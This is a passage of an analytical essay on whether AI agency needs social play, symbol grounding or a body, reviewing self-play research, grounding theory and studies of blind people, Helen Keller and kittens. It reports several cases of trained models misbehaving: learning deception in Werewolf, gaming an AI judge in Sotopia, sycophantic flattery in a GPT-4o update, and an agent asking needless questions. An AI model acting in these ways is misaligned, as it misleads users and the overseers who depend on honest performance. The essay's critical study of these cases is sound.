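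Whether the opponent improves seems to matter. A model that always played against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but it gained less on the reasoning tests than the model that played itself. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case. A copy of Qwen3-4B trained at Kuhn poker against a fixed expert opponent scored zero in all five other games tested, while a copy that learned poker by playing itself scored points in every one. The fixed opponent did less damage when the training game was tic-tac-toe.

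Yuan and colleagues also included Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about cards they can't see themselves. After training on simple versions of all three games, the model improved by 28.7% at a harder form of poker and by 22.9% at a harder form of Hanabi. Its average score on mathematics and science questions rose from 60.7% to 62.8% when it worked alone, from 72.5% to 76.0% in debates between agents, and from 79.1% to 82.2% in cooperative teams. Agents in the debates also ignored each other's messages less often.

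The gains were slightly larger when the model worked with others, as would be expected if it had learned something about dealing with others from the games. But a copy trained only on poker, a competitive game, did exactly as well in the cooperative teams as one trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative game. Some tests are also small. The largest gain, ten points on a mathematics competition, amounts to three more correct answers out of 30.

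*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate the effect of self-play from that of seeing good reasoning. The researchers had a language model write 26 new games to add to SPIRAL's three, then had Qwen3-32B play all of them against itself. The much smaller Qwen3-4B-Base copied those games, including the reasoning, which raised its average on 13 tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then added another 2.4 points. Across four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points, so most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model.

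The opponent may not have been necessary for that part either. When the small model copied the larger one's reasoning on ordinary problems, with no game involved, it reached 60.8%, compared with 60.6% for SPIRAL's three games. The new games did better than both. With the amount of data held constant, going from 4 to 23 families of games raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%. *Witness* (2026) reports that reward training on interactive puzzles also improved a model's performance on puzzles whose rules it had not seen in training.

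All this fits the mildest version of the training-objective explanation. An opponent that keeps improving is an easy source of varied tasks of suitable difficulty, but the results don't show that such tasks have to come from a social partner. Self-play can also teach tricks that work in only one game. *Stratagem* (2026) tries to prevent this by rewarding games in which the model's reasoning was general and adaptive, so the developers choose in advance what should carry over to other tasks.

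### Bargaining, promising and lying

Sotopia, a simulated environment for social tasks, is closer to everyday life than tic-tac-toe, which is only minimally social. Two agents play characters with private goals, such as a seller who wants $2.00 a pound for her apples and a shopkeeper who wants to pay $1.50. A language model then reads the conversation and scores each character from 0 to 10 on how well it achieved its goal.

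*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi et al., 2025) used such conversations to train Qwen2.5-7B. OpenAI's GPT-4o first rated how much each remark had contributed to the outcome. If a character scored 8 and a remark got half the possible credit, the remark earned 4. Remarks could also earn credit for building the relationship or finding something out. The researchers then trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to score new remarks during reinforcement learning.

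On the hardest scenes, the trained model scored 7.81, while a copy that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations scored 6.76. The gain disappeared when GPT-4o judged each remark without seeing what followed, and models trained on those judgments scored 6.69. This makes sense for a social task, because the value of a remark depends largely on how the other person takes it.

GPT-4o scored the new method 0.97 points higher than an earlier one, but human raters scored it only 0.48 points higher. Adding the rewards for relationships and information to the reward for reaching the goal raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 and the human score by only 0.09. Yu and colleagues argue that the model had not simply learned to get high scores from its judge, since the improvement held up with five different judges and five different partners. The human scores suggest that the model did get better at the conversations,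 but improved more at getting high scores from GPT-4o. The tests with different judges and partners also all took place within Sotopia, so they don't show whether a model that bargains better over apples would be better at running a café.

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a single model play every participant in a conversation and rewarded it only at the end. GPT-5, acting as the judge, scored it higher in Sotopia than the model from Yu and colleagues when each talked to the same untrained partner. It improved most at seeking compromises, for which it had received no separate reward. In one scene, a character who wants fried chicken offers to go to a salad bar with his health-conscious friend the next day. But the judge gives partial credit for reaching part of a goal, so compromise was often a good way to earn points.

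They also trained a model on Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to vote them out. The winning side got a reward of 1 and the losing side 0. Training raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves that survived to the end had hidden their identity well in 59% of cases, compared with 35% for those eliminated. So the game taught deception, a social skill that most developers would not want to carry over to other tasks.

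One side always wins at Werewolf, even when everyone plays badly. Models were therefore rewarded for nonsense when their side won, and they began to repeat the instructions or mix languages. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues first had the model imitate games played by human experts. GPT-5 then checked every turn during training and cancelled the reward for poor ones. The researchers report that training easily fails without such measures. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that social intelligence can emerge without human supervision.

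### Approval as the reward

Chatbots already take part in a very simple, one-move social game when people rate their answers. Children also learn from approval, but it comes from people who will later see whether the child was telling the truth. Someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may find out weeks later that the advice was bad, after the rating has already influenced the chatbot's training.

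OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, and that the changes had weakened the main reward. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

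Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human feedback makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A small preference among raters can therefore make agreement much more frequent. For example, if a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time before training, and raters' preferences give agreement one point more reward than correction, it will agree 54% of the time after training with β = 1 and 76% with β = 2.

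A model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time at β = 1, so flattery grows most where the model was already undecided. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that behaviour shifted in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop it from rising, which treats the symptom without making the game any longer.

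Other researchers have tried to get more information from each exchange by training on users' follow-up messages. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a plain yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its original answer with and without the complaint. Training then discourages the words that the complaint makes less likely. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, also use follow-up messages to rewrite poor answers, and they add a reward that takes a user's earlier conversations into account. Both of their methods improved personalisation and instruction-following compared with strong baselines. A written reply gives much more information about what went wrong than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating,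 and earlier conversations give the model some knowledge of the person it is talking to.

An agent trained in a richer social game can still learn the wrong lesson. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an agent with a simulated customer who often left out necessary information, so that the agent had to ask for it. The agent then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and its developers had to add penalties to stop it. The habit of asking had carried over from the social game without the judgment of when to ask.

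### Learning words in order to be understood

The models in these experiments could already use language when the games began. Beuls and Van Eecke propose that artificial agents should instead learn language by communicating, roughly as the child in their "bear-gone" example does. Over time, each agent would build its own set of words and patterns, along with their meanings and uses.

A language model, by contrast, learns about a word from the words that appear near it. "Salmon" and "cod" both appear near "swim" and "dinner", but "cod" appears more often near "chips". Beuls and Van Eecke blame this way of learning for models' need for enormous amounts of data, their biases and their weakness at logical and conversational inference. The last criticism, which rests on studies from 2024 and earlier, is now outdated, since models first trained on text have become strong reasoners. Models still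 need enormous amounts of data, however, and this is the best argument for trying Beuls and Van Eecke's approach.

Their proposal also tests the social-needs claim more cleanly than self-play does, because an agent that starts without human text can't have copied its skills from people. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that agents in other experiments have developed simple signals of their own when the task required them. *The SocialAI School* (2023) provides a set of small environments for such work, based on Tomasello's account of infants at around nine months. They include problems that involve pointing, joint attention, imitation and swapping roles with a partner. But these environments are deliberately minimal, and following a pointing gesture is far simpler than planning a week's bread orders.

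### What the players bring to the game

When a model is first trained on human text, it is hard to tell what self-play teaches it. In the late stages of SPIRAL's training, the models worked through the possibilities case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that a method learned in games carried over to mathematics. But the models had probably already read thousands of proofs by cases written by people. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues mathematically that reinforcement learning filters out strategies that fail and keeps the model's earlier preferences among the rest. If that holds for games, self-play may mostly teach a model to choose among methods it already learned from human text.

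This could explain why the same three games added ten points to Qwen3-4B-Base and only two to Llama. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows how much the starting model can matter. Two versions of OLMo-2, one of which had trained on another 5 billion tokens of text, learned from identical answers with identical random rewards, and the version with more training improved more on average. But random rewards don't always help. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), they left a model slightly worse than before, and in SPIRAL, practice against random opponents also failed. So self-play probably does more than random rewards would, but a gain in a single family of models is weak evidence for a general principle.

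The developers also set the goal, which was to win or satisfy the judge throughout, so no model had to determine its own goals or give up one for another. The experiments therefore leave out the part of agency where Chai and Railton see the clearest difference between AI and living things.

The models also had little to lose from being voted out. In Jiang and colleagues' version of Werewolf, a player whom the others vote out early still gets 75% of the reward if its side wins. It then starts the next game among players who don't remember its lies. By contrast, people who play together every Friday soon learn who bluffs, so a good liar has to find another way to win.

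## Whether understanding words requires a body

In Sotopia, a language model can bargain over the price of apples without ever having held or eaten one. Someone who thinks understanding words requires a body would say that the model doesn't know what it is selling, and that its plans will fail wherever they depend on the things its words refer to. The café agent that ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove could be an example. If this is right, more bargaining practice won't help, because the other players in Sotopia have no physical experience of apples either.

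### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, not just the meaning people read into them. He imagines someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, so that every unknown word leads to more unknown words. A person who already speaks another language might manage, as codebreakers sometimes do, because they know a lot about the world and what people write about. Someone with no first language would never find out what any of the words stand for, and Harnad adds in a footnote that having all of Chinese literature wouldn't help. A language model in its first stage of training is in a similar position.

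Grounding is a link between symbols and the things they stand for outside the system of symbols. Harnad proposes to build it from the bottom up:

1. A sense organ or camera produces images of objects. By comparing these images, the system can judge how alike two horses look.
2. A neural network learns from examples and feedback which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys.
3. The system gives the name "horse" to whatever has these features, and learns "stripes" in the same way.
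4. It combines the names it has learned into descriptions of new things, such as "zebra" = "horse" and "stripes".

Someone who had learned "horse" and "stripes" by looking could recognise their first zebra from the description "a striped horse" alone. Most words can get their grounding from other words in this way, as long as some words are linked directly to things. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad calls the smallest groups of words from which a reader could learn the rest of a dictionary "minimal grounding sets". He thinks people ground these words through their senses and movements, and that language models have no such grounding.

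Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad aimed his problem only at symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. A language model is a neural network, the kind of system Harnad wanted to use to link names to things. But a network that receives only text has no images to link the names to, so the dictionary comparison still fits its data.

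### From a link to a body

Harnad's argument supports only the claim that understanding words requires senses. His system needs a camera and somebody to tell it the names of things, but it doesn't have to move. He says in a footnote that movement is no doubt as important as perception, and assumes that his account of the senses will carry over to it. To conclude that understanding words requires a body, one has to add that the link between words and things must belong to the system itself, and can only come from moving around among those things.

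It is not obvious that understanding words requires a body. A digital agent can open, rename and delete files, so its link between the word "file" and actual files is about as direct as a person's. The same is true of "inbox" and "error message", but not of "egg". According to *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, people's concepts can be grounded in the situation they are in and in regularities of the environment, such as the constant downward pull of gravity, as well as in the body.

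Harnad sees no reason for engineers to demand that symbols have a meaning of their own if ungrounded symbols can do everything people want from a machine. However, he suspects that grounding would improve performance, especially in robots and machine vision. This matters for agency because a lack of grounding could explain why an AI falls short only if it affected what the AI did.

### Language as something people do together

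In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) treat language as an activity rather than a stock of symbols that only need to be linked to things. They work in the enactive tradition of cognitive science, which explains thinking by what living bodies do to maintain themselves. Because they see language as an activity, they reject two assumptions that they find behind the boldest claims about language models: that a language is a complete thing a model could capture, and that text contains everything essential about it. They also think models lack three features of this activity.

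The first is embodiment. People's bodies give them reasons to talk, and when words aren't enough, people can rely on shared experience, such as by tasting a soup together. The second is participation, meaning that speakers work out together what they mean. In ordinary conversation, somebody asks for clarification about every 84 seconds. The third is precariousness, meaning that speakers have something to lose, such as their standing in a group, if the conversation goes wrong.

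Birhane and McGann find all three in "algospeak", the code words people use to get past automatic filters on social media, such as "unalive" for "dead" and "accountants" for "sex workers". These words catch on because users badly want to discuss the subjects and share enough experience to guess what a new word means. Birhane and McGann doubt that a language model would coin such words without a prompt, because no conversation matters to it.

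They compare a language model to a video game like Minecraft, in which the software creates new landscape as the player walks. The player never reaches the end of the world, but the surfaces of objects blur up close. Similarly, a model can always produce more text, but its answers become vague or made up when a user asks for details. They conclude that using a model's output to understand the real world is like using a video game to find one's way around it.

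That conclusion has not held up well. Agents have obtained permits for a café and matched professionals on freelance projects, which they could not have done if their text had no reliable relationship to the world. Birhane and McGann illustrate their argument with a ChatGPT conversation from April 2023, when the model could only answer from its training and the user's messages. Agents now read files, run programs and see the results. They can also learn to ask for clarification, as the agent trained with a simulated customer did.

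Algospeak is a better argument, but it isn't mainly about bodies. People coined "unalive" to get past filters that blocked what they wanted to say. Artificial agents have already invented simple signals, so they might well invent code words if they were rewarded for getting messages past a filter. Birhane and McGann could reply that such an agent would only be raising its score, whereas people who use algospeak could lose contact with others they care about. But then the important difference is whether the speaker has something to lose, and a body is necessary only if nothing else can provide that.

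Part of their thesis also can't be tested with text. They say that fluent output can never be evidence of linguistic agency, because language consists in taking part. By that definition, a model that negotiated every contract perfectly would still not be using language. The definition may be sensible, but it can't explain why an agent buys 3,000 gloves.

### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept that symbols must be linked to something outside them but deny that this requires a body. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. They count a system as intelligent if it has four properties taken from five well-known definitions of intelligence.

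| Property | Does it need grounding? | Why it doesn't need a body |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes, because symbols alone don't make one state better than another | Survival is only one difficult long-term goal, and a digital agent could have others |
| Prediction | No, because statistics of text are enough to predict text | Language models already do it |
| Understanding causes | Yes, because the agent has to act and see what changes | The surroundings can be digital if they follow consistent rules |
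| Learning from experience | Yes, because the agent needs a standard for better and worse results | Programs have mastered chess and Go by trial and error |

Ma and Narayanan's conclusion depends heavily on their definitions. None of the four properties mentions a body, and they set aside feelings, consciousness and the ability to create new goals as human properties that intelligence doesn't require. They would accept "an uncaring computer algorithm that only does as instructed" as intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. But setting and revising goals is a large part of agency. So even if they are right about intelligence, an agent might still need a body, or something else that current systems lack, to decide what to pursue.

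Their answer about physical intuition is also too hasty. They say that an agent in a digital environment doesn't need to know how objects behave. Yet one of their five definitions measures intelligence by success in a wide range of environments, which would include physical ones such as a kitchen. They argue that a system could learn physical intuition without a body, citing work in which AI learned about gravity from images alone. But they concede that this is extremely inefficient, that a body may be the only practical way, and that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems. They also admit that other definitions could lead to different conclusions.

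The definitions can't settle whether a bodiless system with all four properties can be built. Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent that has to earn a set amount of money online in a fixed time. It keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. A human helper moves money and gets it past websites that block bots, but all the ideas must come from the agent. Andon Labs' trial with online businesses came close but was too short to settle the question. An agent that reliably made money this way would be better evidence than the thought experiment.

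They also conclude that intelligence requires grounding, but this may be a weak requirement. They leave open whether text alone can provide grounding, and report that Mollo and Millière think it can. If Mollo and Millière are right, a model trained only on text could meet the requirement.

### What blind people know about colour

Studies of people blind from birth can show how much a person can learn from language about things they have never perceived. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with two sighted groups of 20 and 35 people. The tasks included ordering animals by size and sorting them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people largely agreed. For instance, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups knew elephants and rhinos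 are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

Blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind and where it lives. Someone who knows that an animal is a land mammal can infer that it has legs, but not that it is brown. The disagreement about colour would be surprising if blind people relied on remembered descriptions, because a colour is easier to put into words than a shape.

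But blind people can reason about colour very well. The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way* describes a later study by the same laboratory, in which participants heard about invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand and a triangular yellow gadget. They then judged how likely another object of the same kind was to have the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave the same answers, which they can't have memorised because the objects didn't exist.

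*Haptic Compensation* also mentions a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind people made relatively fewer gestures than sighted people to represent animals and objects too big to handle, but no fewer for things they know by touch, such as bananas.

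These studies are strong evidence that understanding doesn't depend on any one sense, but weaker evidence about a system with no senses. A blind person who hears that a zebra is like a striped horse may have touched a horse, or at least a dog, and felt the ridges on corduroy. A model trained only on text has no such experience to build on.

### Helen Keller and the water pump

The American writer Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness when she was 19 months old. When she was six, her teacher Anne Sullivan began spelling words into her hand. In her autobiography, Keller recalls that she enjoyed copying the finger movements and could spell "doll", but didn't know that she was spelling a word or that words existed. About a month later, Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under a water pump and spelled "water" into the other. Keller suddenly understood that the movements stood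 for the cool water running over her hand. She later earned a degree from Radcliffe College and published a dozen books.

Keller's case shows that a person can become highly competent without sight or hearing, so the link to the world can be much narrower than the one most people have. It also fits Harnad's account well. Keller could produce the right symbols before she knew what they stood for, and she learned their meaning by feeling the thing while somebody named it. Critics of language models might say that the models are still at the stage of copying finger movements. But at that stage Keller could only copy a handful of words, while current models can use words to plan a permit application.

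Keller's case can't show that a body is unnecessary, because she had one. She could touch, taste, smell, move and get hungry. She had also seen and heard for her first year and a half, had begun to talk, and by her own account kept a sound for "water" after her illness. Before Sullivan arrived, she communicated with her family through dozens of homemade signs. A defender of the social-needs claim could also cite her case, since Sullivan, a devoted teacher, spent all day with her and answered nearly everything she did. It is also a single case, which Keller wrote down from memory about fifteen years later.

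### What models know about touch and movement

Language models can have far less contact with things than Keller did. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used 4,442 English words to test what models know about bodily experience. Thousands of people had rated how strongly they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including touch and smell, and through actions with five parts of the body. They had also rated the words on seven other dimensions, such as how pleasant or exciting they are. The researchers had four models rate the words under nearly the same instructions. When the models responded that they had no body, the researchers asked them how people experience what each word refers to, so the test measures knowledge about human experience.

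For each dimension, the researchers compared how well a model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with each other. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Kind of dimension | Models trained on text only (GPT-3.5, PaLM) | Models also trained on images (GPT-4, Gemini) | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 16 of 28 |
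| Sensory | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 20 |

The text-only models never reached the human level on a sensory or motor dimension, although both were trained on far more text than any person reads, which supports Harnad. Images seem to have helped, but all six sensory and motor successes came from GPT-4 and none from Gemini. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions closely related to sight in people's ratings. How closely a dimension was related to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement over its text-only predecessor, PaLM. OpenAI and Google may have changed much besides the images between these models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the images.

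GPT-4's results are some evidence against the claim that understanding words requires a body. Its ratings for touch and for hand and arm actions agreed with individual people's ratings more closely than those people's ratings agreed with each other. Individual ratings vary a lot, so a model that always gives a typical answer will agree fairly well with everybody. But GPT-4 has no body, so it must have learned the typical answer from text and pictures.

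Xu and colleagues suggest that models may do especially poorly on movement because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because concepts of movement depend more than others on having a body. If the first explanation is right, better data would help. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a recent study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' ratings. This supports the first explanation, since the models improved without a body, though the ratings they trained on came from people reporting what their own bodies feel.

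The four models date from 2023, and Xu and colleagues found that the later DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. Models that give ratings similar to people's may also still differ from people in other ways. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models and found them much closer to people in how they rate abstract concepts than in how they anchor the meaning of those concepts.

### Language as a compressed model of the world

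Text-only models can learn about bodily experience because people have put much of what they know into language. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that a vocabulary is a store of discoveries. Hardly anyone could invent number words alone, but children learn them, along with thousands of other useful distinctions, when they learn to talk. A system that learns to predict text has to work out the structure that produced the text, and so forms a compressed model of the world as people see it. According to Lupyan et al., this model includes relationships between colours or sounds and between causes and effects, which many researchers thought nobody could learn from text.

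In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) shows how much language compresses information by comparing file sizes. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, and all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. Language keeps the facts that people care about and drops most of the rest, which leaves far fewer possibilities when predicting what comes next. Rothschild thinks this is why, by 2024, only AI systems with extensive training in language had become good at reasoning across many subjects.

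Lupyan et al. also cite evidence that language shapes human thinking. Deaf children without access to a sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning and, like the first Nicaraguan signers, with understanding what others believe. Adults who lose language after a stroke do worse on nonverbal reasoning tasks and may fail to see that cherries and bricks are similar in colour. But they still understand other people's beliefs fairly well, which suggests that language helps to build this ability, which people can then use without words.

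Other researchers think language is mainly for communication, because the brain areas that process sentences show little activity when people do arithmetic or think about someone's beliefs. Lupyan et al. reply that a skill can depend on language while a person learns it and later rely on a different part of the brain. That is plausible, so brain scans of adults are a poor test of how they learned a skill. Evidence from stroke patients isn't decisive either, because a stroke may damage more than language.

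If Lupyan et al. are right, a language model benefits from the bodily experience of the people who wrote its training text, but only from what they thought worth mentioning. A recipe for tomato sandwiches doesn't explain how ripe tomatoes feel or that the kitchen must be cool, because every cook knows these things. An agent that plans with words will therefore tend to make mistakes about facts too obvious to write down. The café agent's repeated trouble with fresh tomatoes is the kind of mistake one would expect.

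### Towers of blocks

*Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) argues that thinking comes first and language extends it. Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, points out that mice and infants can handle new physical situations without language. He thinks brains are built from the start to make models of the world, which let an animal estimate the results of its actions and choose accordingly. Language then lets people share these models and recombine them for situations nobody has experienced.

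His main example is a task in which people look at a picture of stacked blocks and judge whether the tower will fall. Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick, working with Tenenbaum, wrote a program that accurately predicts people's judgments. It reconstructs the blocks in three dimensions and simulates the next few moments with approximate physics, as a video game does. It needs no training on towers. The program can also predict whether bumping a table would knock more red or more yellow blocks to the floor.

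Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues gave similar pictures of towers to language models that had also learned from images. In results published in January 2025, the models could name the colours of the blocks but struggled to match people's judgments of whether the towers were stable. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones have become good at the visual games of ARC-AGI-3, where they also have to work out what objects do. This progress makes it risky to treat the old result as a limit, though it is no substitute for a new test with towers.

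Language models did much better when they only had to translate the problem into code. Tenenbaum and his colleagues described scenes to people in words, such as several tall red stacks in the middle of a table and a few short stacks at the edge. A language model turned each description into code for a physical simulation, and the simulation gave the answer. Averaged over a few translations and simulation runs, the answers matched people's judgments almost as well as in the version with pictures.

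Tenenbaum takes this as evidence that language alone isn't enough, and the experiment supports him for the models of that time. It doesn't support the claim that understanding words requires a body, because the missing knowledge came from a simulation, which has no body, only rules about how things fall. A digital agent could run such a program whenever it needed one. It would also need to notice when physics matters, which the café agent might not have done with its eggs.

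Lupyan et al. and Tenenbaum make opposite predictions. Lupyan et al. expect that AI trained without language would struggle to draw analogies and to understand other people's thoughts. Tenenbaum expects that AI built mainly on language will remain uneven. He notes that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a hard mathematics contest for high-school students but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. The performance of the leading models of late 2026 isn't evidence for one prediction over the other, because developers have trained those models on images and rewards as well as text.

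Tenenbaum acknowledges that scientists wrote at least part of the code in every area where such simulations predict people's reasoning well. He and his colleagues are working on a system that assembles small models for itself. An early version can judge the strength of players from the results of team matches, even when it learns that one of them had a stomach virus. But the material for these models comes from a language model, and so indirectly from people. Children gain physical knowledge without anyone writing code for them. Some of it may come from evolution, as it seems to for Wood's chicks, and some from years of knocking towers over.

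## Whether learning requires moving and acting with a body

Many psychologists and roboticists believe that people learn about causes, space and objects mainly by seeing what their own movements do. A child who knocks over a tower of blocks, for example, can push the next one harder or lower down and see what changes, which a child who only watches towers fall can't do.

Watching shows which things happen together, but often not which causes the other. A baby who sees a light come on whenever her father stands by the door can't tell whether he, the door or the switch is responsible until she presses the switch herself. Someone who steps forward sees near things grow faster than distant ones, and can connect this change to the step. Turning a cup around shows that it has a back. If people could learn such things only by moving, a model that had read and watched everything ever published would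 still not have learned them.

### Every known general intelligence has had a body

Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as people across a broad range of tasks, needs a body. Even a simple plan for crossing a building depends on the headroom and how much weight the floor can carry. Descriptions also leave a lot out. Someone who asks "can I eat this banana?" may want to know whether it is ripe, whose it is or whether it is made of wax, and any explanation of ripeness ultimately depends on people having eaten bananas of that shade.

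They add that there is no agreed test for AGI, so most researchers won't be convinced that a system has it until the system has controlled a robot in uncontrolled surroundings for a long time. They may be right about researchers, but a system could have AGI before it convinced anyone. Their examples of language model failures, such as errors in common-sense reasoning, also come from 2023 models.

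Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, their report on a 2025 workshop, points out that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees show complex behaviour continuous with that of humans.

This inference is weak because, as Bakshi noted about humans, a property shared by the known examples may be incidental. Every intelligent animal also consists of cells and had at least one parent, but few people would say a machine needs either to be intelligent. The octopus is a useful second case because its ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. But sponges also have bodies, so having a body doesn't distinguish intelligent animals from other animals. Digital agents are the first candidates for intelligence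 without a body, and counting only "agreed" cases excludes them until people accept them as intelligent.

Neither paper strictly argues for a physical body. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied if they sense and act on their surroundings, and Tan and Jaiswal include virtual environments. In *An Eye for an 'I'*, a master's thesis in logic, Miller (2025) argues that an agent must be able to sense and manipulate the world outside it. Miller allows that a program can be an agent within a simple game, though its agency is then as limited as the game. By that reasoning, an AI with access to software, markets and employees could have a good deal of agency.

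### Kittens on a carousel

In the most famous experiment on this question, published in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and then put them in a lit carousel, two at a time, for three hours a day. One kitten could walk around and pulled the other in a small carrier, so the second kitten saw much the same things without being able to walk.

Afterwards the kittens faced a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface directly beneath one half and far below the other. In the main group of eight pairs, the walking kittens stepped down on the shallow side in all 12 of their trials, while the carried kittens chose the two sides about equally often. After two days of moving freely in the light, the carried kittens also avoided the deep side.

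*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up experiment in which Hein and colleagues covered each kitten's eyes in turn, so that it saw with one eye while walking and with the other while being carried. The kittens later avoided the visual cliff when using the first eye but not when using the second. General timidity can't explain this difference, because each kitten was tested with both eyes.

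Held also studied adults wearing prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. People who walked around in the prisms learned to correct for the shift, while people pushed in a wheelchair by an experimenter did not. In 1964 Held and a colleague let people drive the wheelchair themselves, and they still didn't adapt. If that result is right, adapting requires making the movement that needs correcting, in this case walking, and controlling where one goes is not enough.

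Other laboratories had trouble repeating these results. Bermejo and colleagues list seven studies that found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and two in which people adapted without moving at all. By the late 1970s, most researchers had concluded that moving helps but isn't essential.

In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues tested whether the carried kittens had simply been bored. Some kittens that couldn't walk watched toy cars race around a track. Others could drive a small cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, but kittens that spent as long in the light with nothing to hold their attention did not. Attention therefore seems to matter more than walking. However, the kittens that watched the cars moved their heads a lot, and Bermejo and colleagues think these small movements may have taught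 them about depth.

"Passive" is also a vague description of what a learner does. Bermejo and colleagues distinguish between starting, controlling and monitoring a movement. In their own experiment, they used a sling to move blindfolded people's arms towards a sound. One participant reported having been practically asleep and another had followed every movement closely, though both would have looked passive to an observer.

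### Crawling to the edge

Babies who have just learned to crawl will go over the edge of a bed, but a few weeks later they avoid it. Campos and colleagues (1992), in *Early Experience and Emotional Development*, found that experience of moving around accounted for this wariness among infants of the same age. Time in a wheeled baby walker had a similar effect. One infant they followed, who had an orthopaedic disability, showed no wariness until he could move around.

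Infants who crawl early may differ from others in many ways, so Dahl and colleagues (2013) chose at random which infants would gain experience of moving themselves. *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights* describes how these infants, who couldn't yet crawl, learned to drive a motorised cart by pulling a joystick. The training took 15 days, according to LiveScience's *How Babies Learn to Fear Heights*. When experimenters then lowered infants towards the deep and shallow sides of a visual cliff, heart rates differed more between the two sides in infants who had driven than in those who had not.

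The researchers propose that infants learn to steady themselves by what they see at the edges of their vision. As a baby crawls, the floor and furniture stream past. At a drop-off, the nearest surface is suddenly far away, the streaming almost stops, and the baby may feel unsteady. A carried baby may be looking in any direction, so it has little reason to rely on this signal. Consistent with this explanation, the cart made infants warier to the extent that it made them sway more when the experimenters moved the walls around them.

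The psychologist Karen Adolph thinks infants learn what their own bodies can do at an edge, and doubts that they are learning to fear heights. *Fear of Heights in Infants?* sets out this view. In The World's *Fear of heights seems pretty normal and even sensible* (2015), she notes that babies learn about drop-offs separately as they come to sit, crawl, walk along furniture and walk unaided, which should not be necessary if they were learning a general fear. Medical Xpress' *Infants' avoidance of drop-off reflects specific motor ability, not fear* (2012) reports that infants who have learned to avoid a drop while crawling don't carry this over to walking.

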